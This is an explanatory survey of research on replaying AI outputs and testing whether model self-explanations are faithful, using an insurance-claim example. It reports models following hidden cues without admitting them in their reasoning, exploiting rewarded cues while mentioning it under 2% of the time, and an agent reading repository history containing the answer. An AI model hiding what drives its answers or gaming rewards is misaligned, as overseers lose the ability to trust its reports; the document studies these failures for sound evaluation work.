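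Some tasks are too easy to show any benefit from higher reasoning effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort levels, although one of them cost $1.00 at low effort and $2.71 at high. The comparison also led the experimenters to look for faults in their checking software, because the same failures had appeared at all five levels.

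Effort also changes how an agent works. In the original repository tasks, the project's history contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of effort therefore probably came from finding the fix. At higher effort, the insurer's agent might look up past decisions on other claims, and a mock replay would have no stored results for those searches.

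Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. On the terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. Some of the gain may come just from having a second attempt. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer, which the insurer doesn't have for a disputed claim.

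### Generating several tokens at once

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in whatever order it selects. Filling one blank per step is slow, so many systems fill several at once, which is called parallel decoding.

In *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes small prompt changes matter more. They gave school mathematics problems to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, using eight prompts that differed only in single words or characters, such as an added quotation mark. They compared it with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model.

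| Model and decoding method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, left to right | 91.66% | 0.91 points |
| LLaDA, one token per step | 77.64% | 1.07 points |
| LLaDA, all tokens above 80% confidence | 76.77% | 1.44 points |
| LLaDA, two tokens per step | 74.28% | 3.18 points |
| LLaDA, four tokens per step | 66.02% | 3.79 points |

The gap was about three and a half times as large when the model filled four blanks at a time as when it filled one. The model predicts the tokens in a step separately, so they may not fit together. A small prompt change can also alter which blank it fills first. In one example, the model started at different positions for two nearly identical prompts, and the texts later diverged.

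The smallest gaps in the table are about as large as the effect of changing the hardware. With one token per step, running the same prompt on another type of GPU changed accuracy by up to 0.84 points. In a test with 32-bit numbers, two types of GPU gave the same accuracy for every prompt.

Parallel decoding made little difference when the wording changed more. Across eight prompts with the same meaning but different wording and style, the gap was 10.3 points when the system generated one token per step and 10.6 points when it filled every blank above 90% confidence. So the larger effect in the table applies to tiny edits, and mainly to systems that fill a fixed number of blanks per step.

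### The same model name, a different system

Providers that offer the same open-weight model may run it on different chips and software. They may also use quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. Quantization changes the token scores in the same way on every run, so replays on a quantized copy can match one another and still differ from the original model's output.

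Changing the model or the temperature can change the response even with the same seed, as Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page warns. In one common sampling method, the seed produces a number between 0 and 1, and the software adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order until the total exceeds that number. Suppose the number is 0.63 in the customer-support example. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, so the software picks it. At a temperature of 2, its probability is only 0.453, so the software picks escalation instead. A change in the model's weights can also shift the probabilities enough to change the choice.

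The same fact can help detect quantization. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would draw using the same seed. The method could tell a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. This shows that quantization measurably affects the text, but not how often it would change a refusal into a payment.

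The method needs the model's weights, so it won't work for the insurer's closed model. The reviewer can instead compare many outputs from two periods and test whether they come from the same distribution. This may show that the service has changed, but not which version produced a particular summary.

When a provider updates a model without changing its name, the new weights give different scores for the same prompt. Suppose the model recommended refusing a claim in March, the provider updated it in April, and the reviewer replays the claim 20 times in May. The replays only show what the May system does with the March file. If all 20 recommend payment, the March model may still have recommended refusal every time it was run, and if all 20 recommend refusal, the March recommendation may still have been a rare result.

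An unnoticed update can also look like an effect of wording. If the reviewer runs the original request before the update and the reworded one after it, she has changed two things at once. She can reduce this risk by alternating the two versions, so that an update affects both. She can also rerun a small set of old requests every week, since a sudden shift in many of their outputs would suggest the provider has changed something.

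Measuring the effect of switching models takes repeated runs. In one of the *ReasonBENCH* tests, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs. A developer who compared them only once would have had about a 12% chance of not seeing o4-mini score higher.

### Seeds and guidance scale in image generators

Many image generators start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps until a picture remains. The seed determines the starting noise, so changing only the prompt leaves that noise the same. Some generators also add noise during these steps, and the seed determines that too.

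The guidance scale, w, controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. The model makes one prediction of the noise without the prompt, u, and one with it, c. The software combines them as

guided prediction = u + w × (c − u)

At w = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. A higher value exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If u is 0.2 and c is 0.3 for some part of the picture, w = 7.5 gives 0.95. High values usually make pictures follow the prompt more closely, but they reduce variety and can make pictures look unnatural.

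Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether adding "elderly" to "a householder in a flooded kitchen" makes the kitchen look more run-down. The kitchens will differ anyway if each picture has a new seed, but if she uses the same seed, model, guidance scale and number of steps for both prompts, the added word is the only deliberate difference. She should first generate the original picture twice with the same seed to check that it comes out the same.

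One pair shows the effect for only one starting noise, so she should repeat the comparison with perhaps 30 seeds. The result also applies only to the guidance scale she used, because a word that has little visible effect at a low scale may have a large one at a high scale.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applied a similar approach to image editing by varying the words in the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The editing model, InstructPix2Pix, produced snowy scenes when the instruction contained "snowing" and not otherwise. Different forms of the word also gave different results, so a purely grammatical edit may still change the picture.

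## Whether explanations hold up when the prompt changes

If all 20 unchanged replays of the insurance claim recommend refusal, and all 20 summaries give the 41 empty days as the reason, the reviewer has shown only that the explanation stayed the same across those replays. She may also want to test whether the empty days led to the refusal, and whether the explanation would let her predict the recommendation for a slightly different claim. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

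Suppose the file also contains a claims handler's note saying "I'd turn this one down", and without the note the system nearly always recommends payment. Every summary mentions the 41 days, so the explanation is stable, but it leaves out the note, which helped determine the result. The explanation may still help a reader predict what the system would do in other cases. They would expect payment if the house had stood empty for only 12 days, and that could well be right even with the note in the file.

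A summary that mentions both the note and the 41 days names the causes, but a reader still can't tell whether the note would lead to a refusal at 29 days. If the policy gives two sufficient grounds for refusal, the explanation may also be unstable, citing one ground in some replays and the other in the rest, without being false in either case.

### Stability across prompts and runs

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for instance whether two shops' listings are for the same camera. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B do this on ten datasets. For each decision, the model also scored how much each field, such as the title or price, had contributed. The researchers used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason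 step by step, and an instruction with ten worked examples.

They ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of fields in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones. For Claude and Llama, τ was often between 0 and 0.5, meaning that, ignoring ties, two prompts put a given pair of fields in the same order 50% to 75% of the time. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, which corresponds to the same order 80% of the time.

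These correlations are low, but some of the datasets have only three fields, so swapping two adjacent fields in the ranking reduces τ from 1 to 0.33. The prompts also differed more than paraphrases do, since the worked examples showed the model what an explanation should look like. Teofili and colleagues repeated everything five times at temperature zero, and their overall measures of explanation quality varied by less than 5%. As with accuracy, though, individual explanations can change even when the average is stable.

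The models' explanations also conflicted with one another when the style of prompt stayed the same. A model's scores for individual words often implied a ranking unrelated to the one implied by its scores for whole fields. Teofili and colleagues also asked each model to edit the records so that its decision would reverse. Only 32% to 37% of the fields ChatGPT-5 edited were among those it had ranked as most important, and for Claude the figure was 14% to 36%.

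Reasons can also vary between runs of the same request. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace saying to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Most of the new lists left him out, and the researchers asked the models why they hadn't mentioned him.

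They did this 100 times for each of 50 lists, at a temperature of 0.4. Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason in 71% of its replies on average, but the rate ranged from 16% to 99% depending on the list. For many lists, it gave the inserted reason in some runs and an unrelated one in others. One unrelated reason was that Einstein "overshadowed" other scientists. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, Qwen3-235B gave it only 18% of the time.

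DeepSeek-R1 gave the milder reason in 35% of replies and Qwen3-8B in 14%. The DeepSeek figure is probably too low because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked why an item was missing even when it wasn't. They report as many follow-up questions as insertions, yet with the milder reasons DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item 44% of the time.

Context can change a self-report even when nothing relevant has happened. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive they found a situation. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 immediately after it called a tool named "reset_state", although its functional state had not changed. These ratings don't give reasons for a decision, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations like the insurer's.

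Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models choices between risky options. When the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models chose more like a rational economic agent, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made much the same choices either way. If the reviewer adds "explain in detail" to the insurer's request, the explanation she gets may be for a different decision, so she should first check that the split between refusals and payments stays the same.

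### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

To find out whether an explanation names the cause of an answer, researchers need a case where they know the cause. The usual method is a hint test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the answer in the cue.
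4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

The result is the share of switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue. In the insurance example, the reviewer could add the handler's note to a file that had led to payment. If the summary then recommends refusal, the reviewer could check whether it mentions the note.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early work. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biasing features into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning traces of Claude models by cutting them short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing them. How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks.

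The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Young, when the cue had changed the answer, it was mentioned in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. When training rewarded the models for exploiting a cue, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

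Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, or 5,976 runs per type of cue. The table shows how many runs switched to the cued answer, and how often each of two scoring methods counted the trace as acknowledging the cue.

| Cue | Runs that switched | Credited by Claude Sonnet 4 | Credited by keywords, then three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained from a database without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
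| Answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the model supposedly gave before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the cue that gives a professor's opinion. The keyword search credited any trace that contained a phrase such as "professor said", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the trace relied on the cue to reach its answer. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and then builds a separate argument for the same answer could therefore pass the keyword search and fail Claude's review. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study by Young, found overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases, depending only on the scoring method.

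Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky. Under Claude Sonnet 4's scoring, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the 39% in the Anthropic paper, but the gap is not evidence that explanations improved. Young attributes it mainly to more explicit cues, looser scoring and possible updates to the hosted model. In Young's data, rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

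Young ran each question only once with and once without each cue, so some answers may have switched by chance. A sixth cue only moved the target answer to the first position, and 186 runs switched to that answer. If most of those switches were chance, a similar number of the 650 switches in the last row of the table could be too. Those runs would have no influence for the trace to acknowledge, so 35.5% may be too low. Replaying each unchanged question several times would have shown how often answers switch by chance.

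### Traces and visible answers

The reviewer may see only the one-page summary, and this matters a great deal. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the cue in the traces and the visible answers of the same 12 models, across 10,506 cases where the model had given the answer in the cue:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
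| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces contained such words, but none of its 819 visible answers did. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest share of cases in the "trace only" group, at 19.6%.

Part of this gap may come from the task, since the prompt told the models to select one answer and there was little reason to discuss a professor in a short reply. The keywords may also contribute, because they included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a brief answer. An insurance summary that is supposed to give reasons might mention the cue more often. Still, a reviewer who can get the trace should read it, because a cue missing from the summary may well be there.

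### Cues that reach the model through tools

Most hint tests put an obvious cue in the user's message, but an insurer's AI agent is more likely to find one in an old email or a database entry. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested both placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. It is either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it.

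Gema and colleagues counted a trace only if the model wrote in it that it had decided to fit the answer to the preference. A mention alone was not enough. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool than when the user supplied it, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also met it less often when they had to infer the preference.

Those percentages cover only answers that matched the cue. To include the rest, the researchers calculated

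unreported adoption = share of answers that match the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half of the answers match the cue and the decision appears in 60% of those answers' traces, unreported adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In every model, unreported adoption was higher for tool results than for user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Some of those matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appeared with cues for two opposite sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. The actual rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model had not taken a firm position without the cue, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The comparison between tool results and user messages is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the cue's text was identical in both.

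One version of the system instructions told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that the models became worse at reporting cues in user messages. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Higher reasoning effort reduced unreported adoption in both GPT-OSS models but made little or no difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling.

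Gema and colleagues also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could spot answers that followed a cue. Given one transcript where the answer followed the cue and one where it didn't, the model gave a higher score to the one that followed the cue 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the trace improved this by only 1 or 2 points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. For an insurer whose agent gets most of its information through tools, reading the traces may therefore add little to reading the outputs.

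### An incomplete explanation or a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete traces with false ones. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so a trace may omit the cue without being false. They applied other tests to traces that a hint test had marked as unfaithful. One replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Another retrained the model to forget a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces suitable for the retraining test contained a step that the answer depended on.

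Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the answer in the cue. From these they estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue (the same calculation as pass@k). With the professor cue, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. This is good evidence that reasons vary between identical runs, since the prompt and the answer were the same and only some of the traces mentioned the professor. With cues in metadata or marked by black squares, increasing k hardly raised the chance. They take the contrast to mean that omissions of the professor mostly reflected incompleteness.

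Their objection is right about what an omission proves, but the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces have an 89% chance of including at least one mention. A reviewer usually has only the recorded trace. If it omits the handler's note, she misses the note, whether the trace is incomplete or false. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. The reviewer should therefore read the traces of several replays, because a cause missing from the original may appear in another.

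### Whether an explanation helps predict other answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to hint tests. The tests can score a model only when it switches its answer to follow a misleading cue, and models should stop doing this as they improve. The researchers propose measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer similar questions, as a faithful explanation should.

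The researchers took cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model made a yes-or-no decision about one case and explained it. The researchers then picked a second real case that differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age, and had five other models predict the first model's decision on it. Each of the five was given the first case and the decision on it, and made one prediction without the explanation and then one with it.

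If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, then

gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The second measure is needed because predictors who are already right 95% of the time can improve by 5 points at most. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the normalised gain is 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion.

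An explanation might help predictors only because it contains general knowledge, such as the risk factors for heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues had other models that made the same decision write explanations for it. These explanations helped the predictors less than the model's own did, even when the other models were stronger. The self-explanations therefore seem to contain information about the model that other models lack.

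The normalised gain probably understates how good the explanations are, because each model gave only one output per case. If a model outputs yes in 60% of runs on a borderline case, no one can predict a single run with certainty, even with a perfect explanation. The formula still treats the resulting prediction errors as avoidable. Replaying the cases would show how many of the errors an explanation could have prevented.

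Explanations can also make predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

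Misleading explanations did not generally involve sensitive characteristics. In the income task, they were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people had different levels of education, while a difference in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble stating the most relevant factors, rather than hiding social bias.

The reviewer can use the same method on a small scale. She gives two colleagues the original file and recommendation, but shows the explanation to only one of them. Both then predict the recommendation for versions of the file with 12, 29 and 35 empty days, and for one in which the householder was in hospital. She runs each version several times and compares the results with the predictions. Two people and four versions make this only a rough check, but it could expose an explanation that leads readers to predict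 the wrong recommendation.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A more demanding test is to ask a model to edit an input so that its own decision would reverse. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models this test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using small problems such as predicting whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. For each problem, they ran the model on every possible combination of features, between 1,600 and 1,936 of them, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

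When asked only for a change to reverse the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but its edits overshot by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full range on the three problems. To make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income problem, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time, compared with 3% when not asked for it.

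For the insurance claim, "I would have recommended payment if the house had been empty for two days" is probably true but gives little indication of where the limit is. If the limit is 30 days, the more specific statement "I would have recommended payment if it had been empty for 38 days" is false, and a reviewer who relied on it would wrongly expect a householder who had been away for 38 days to get paid.

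These failures persisted when the researchers changed the settings and the wording. At a temperature of 1 instead of 0, the models still gave edits that either worked or were small, but rarely both. None of 20 rewordings of each request solved the problem for Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. To test whether the model's decisions near the limit were too unstable to predict, the researchers wrote 50 versions of the income question and ran them at a temperature of 1. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

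The two papers share a first author, and their results are compatible. The 2026 study grouped numbers into broad categories, so a predictor mostly needed to know which features mattered and in which direction. The 2025 study required the exact point at which the decision changed. A model can correctly explain that a long vacancy counts against a claim and still be wrong about the length at which the decision changes. The models in the 2025 study are also old, so its result may not hold for current ones.

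Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results for larger models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on the logical relation between pairs of sentences. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that reversed the model's decision rose by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. The trend can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also found no clear relationship between size and normalised gain among proprietary models.

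Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, but not whether a smaller edit would have reversed the decision. Their result therefore doesn't show that larger models can identify the point at which their decisions change. They did find that a prompt can make an explanation look better without making it more accurate. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched human judgement better, but reversed the decision less often. If the insurer chose a prompt because its explanations read well, those explanations could be less accurate.

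Training may help more than prompting. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out one word of a text at a time to find the word that most affected a model's prediction, then trained the model to name or replace it. After training, the share of one-word edits that reversed the prediction rose from 30% to 60% in a 13-billion-parameter model judging the sentiment of short texts. Training on one style of explanation also improved others. But the models were small and old, a few scores fell, and the training examples were produced in much the same way as the test.

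### Weak and strong changes

All these tests change something and check whether the answer changes too. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether the change was large enough to matter. If the reviewer changes 41 empty days to 40, the recommendation should stay the same, so an unchanged recommendation is not evidence against the explanation.

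Le and colleagues rate the strength of a change from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that the meaning is the same, or that the change has no bearing on the reasoning.
- 1 means a small change that doesn't remove support for an answer.
- 2 means a change that clearly weakens or removes support for the answer without favouring another option.
- 3 means a change that clearly shifts support to another option.

Changing 41 days to 12 would probably rate a 3. Replacing the plumber's name would be a 0, however many words it altered.

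A person rated 96 altered questions and 96 altered reasoning traces on this scale. A model grader's ratings had a correlation of about 0.89 with the person's for both questions and traces. Cosine distance, a common measure of difference in meaning, had almost no correlation with the person's ratings. It compares two texts without using the question, so it doesn't measure whether the difference matters.

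Le and colleagues then applied the grader to an existing collection of altered reasoning traces. It rated more than half of the changes 0 or 1, and for most models it rated fewer than 10% of them 3. Earlier researchers had expected even these weak edits to change the answers, so when the answers stayed the same, they may have wrongly blamed the explanations.

Changes to the question generally affected the answer more than equally strong changes to the trace. This was true of strong changes, which should alter the answer, and of weak ones, which shouldn't. Le and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison has to stay within one type of change. Results from a test that edits the claim file therefore can't be compared with results from a test that edits the reasoning trace to decide which model gives better explanations.

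The rating is also limited because it measures how much a change ought to matter according to a person, or a grader following a person's criteria. If the insurance model relies on the handler's note, deleting the note might rate a 0 and still reverse the recommendation. That would be the most important finding, but a reviewer who had discarded low-rated changes beforehand would miss it.

The objection is weaker against the prediction test, because the predictors get the same pair of cases with and without the explanation. A weak change may leave little for an explanation to add, but it favours neither condition. Comparing normalised gains from two different sets of cases is still doubtful, since one set may contain many more decisive changes than the other.

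### Whether faithfulness tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of explanations rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models. The tests assume that the same input gives the same output, but outputs and explanations vary between runs. They assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions, but removing a comma can change an answer. They also assume that each part of the input contributes independently, so that deleting an important part should change the decision. A language model may instead use general knowledge and, for example, still classify a review as negative after every negative word is removed.

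Researchers can deal with the first two problems by measuring baseline variation and prompt sensitivity separately, as with the 50 versions of the income question. The third problem is harder to deal with, but changing two features at once, as some pairs in the prediction test do, at least avoids relying on single deletions. A result that seems to break the third assumption can also be informative. If the output is still a refusal after researchers remove every mention of the 41 days, the stated reason was not necessary for the refusal.

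Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, which they call actionability. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness. Their criticisms are best read as requirements for a good test.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model generates an explanation like any other text. It has no record of the parameters and internal calculations that produced its first answer, so it can't report them. Sarkar gives the example of a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and available in legal databases, but the case didn't exist.

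The prediction results are consistent with this, because an explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without describing its calculations. But they suggest that self-explanations are more informative than an outsider's guess. Sarkar also considers self-explanations useful as arguments that people can examine critically. The reviewer can judge whether the refusal is justified by checking the 41 days against the file and the policy, whether or not they influenced the model. But to find out how the system will treat the next householder, she has to test the explanation against the system's behaviour.

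## Finding which part of a prompt, reasoning trace or agent run caused an output

A reviewer can use counterfactual replays to search for the cause of an output without relying on the model's own explanation. She can change a word in the prompt, a sentence in the reasoning trace, a turn in a conversation or a step in an agent run. The results are harder to interpret when more follows the change, because everything after it can change too.

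### The smallest part of a prompt that makes a difference

For an ordinary credit-scoring program, a counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had asked for $16,000 less. This doesn't work for a generative system, because rerunning the same prompt may also reverse the result. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) therefore compares sets of outputs instead of single ones.

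In one experiment, GPT-2, an early, small language model, wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and each story was scored for sentiment. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, although many stories were still negative. The word therefore made the average score negative, but no one can tell whether it made any particular story negative.

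A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of prompt parts whose removal moves a score past a threshold, when removing only some of them would not. The user picks the score and the threshold. An average may be enough for sentiment, but a company worried about rare toxic outputs would use the share of outputs that are toxic and set the threshold close to zero.

The search has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt several times, have a classifier score the outputs, and stop if they don't show the unwanted property often enough.
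2. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, run the masked prompt the same number of times, and do this for every word or sentence in turn.
3. List each one whose masking alone takes the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the others into pairs and larger sets, and test those until the search has found enough explanations or run out of time.

The last step can find causes that appear more than once in the prompt, like the 41 days in the insurance file, but it takes many more replays. With 40 sentences and 20 replays of each version, testing single sentences takes 800 replays, and testing all 780 pairs takes another 15,600.

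Goethals and colleagues tried the search on two small open models. They generated 10 outputs per prompt version to measure political leaning and sentiment, and 100 to measure toxicity. In one case, the model OLMo wrote a news article from a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. A classifier labelled the article right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, but masking "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1 of 10.

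The word "to" is unlikely to have made the article right-leaning, but the drop is too large to be chance. The underscores may have changed the kind of text the model wrote, whichever word they covered. Ten outputs are also too few when the true rate is near the threshold. If a system produces the unwanted property 60% of the time and masking has no effect, ten outputs will still contain fewer than five cases about one time in six. At that rate, masking each word of a ten-word headline in turn would yield one or two false explanations.

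Goethals and colleagues got better evidence by testing new headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most consistently in explanations and found 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%, but the researchers didn't test replacing other words in the same headlines.

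They did run such a comparison for sentiment. Paraphrasing the sentences that the search had identified lowered the average negativity of the resulting stories from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing any sentence, although the random choice included an identified sentence in about a third of cases.

If the system behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains, the search finds nothing. For example, if the insurer's model recommends refusal whichever sentence the reviewer masks, the cause may be the model or its general instructions rather than the details of this claim.

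### Sentences that change the course of a reasoning trace

Researchers can resample a reasoning trace by keeping it up to a fixed point and having the model write a new continuation from there. Masking a sentence would instead leave a gap that the model would never have produced.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for every sentence in a trace. They generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that began just before it, so that the model had to write that sentence again. They discarded the new sentences that meant much the same as the old one, because those reveal little about what would have happened without it. Then they compared the final answers:

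importance = Σ_a p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here q(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with the original sentence, and p(a) is the share with a different one. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the original sentence led to refusal 90% of the time and other sentences led to refusal 40% of the time, the importance would be 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

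An older method interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. By that measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most. With resampling, the sentences that mattered most set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over an earlier step. A likely reason is that a calculation often follows from a plan, so a model that has to rewrite the calculation does much the same one again unless the plan changes.

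One test problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. If the model were forced to answer at that point, it would probably give 20, even in a trace where it later checks the number another way and corrects itself. Resampling lets the trace continue, so the result reflects the later correction.

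The main results come from 20 traces produced by one model with 14 billion parameters, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, because no sentence can change the answer much if the answer is always the same. They also measured which earlier sentences the model's attention focused on, and what happened when they blocked attention to a sentence. Both measures correlated only weakly with resampling, at about 0.2 on average.

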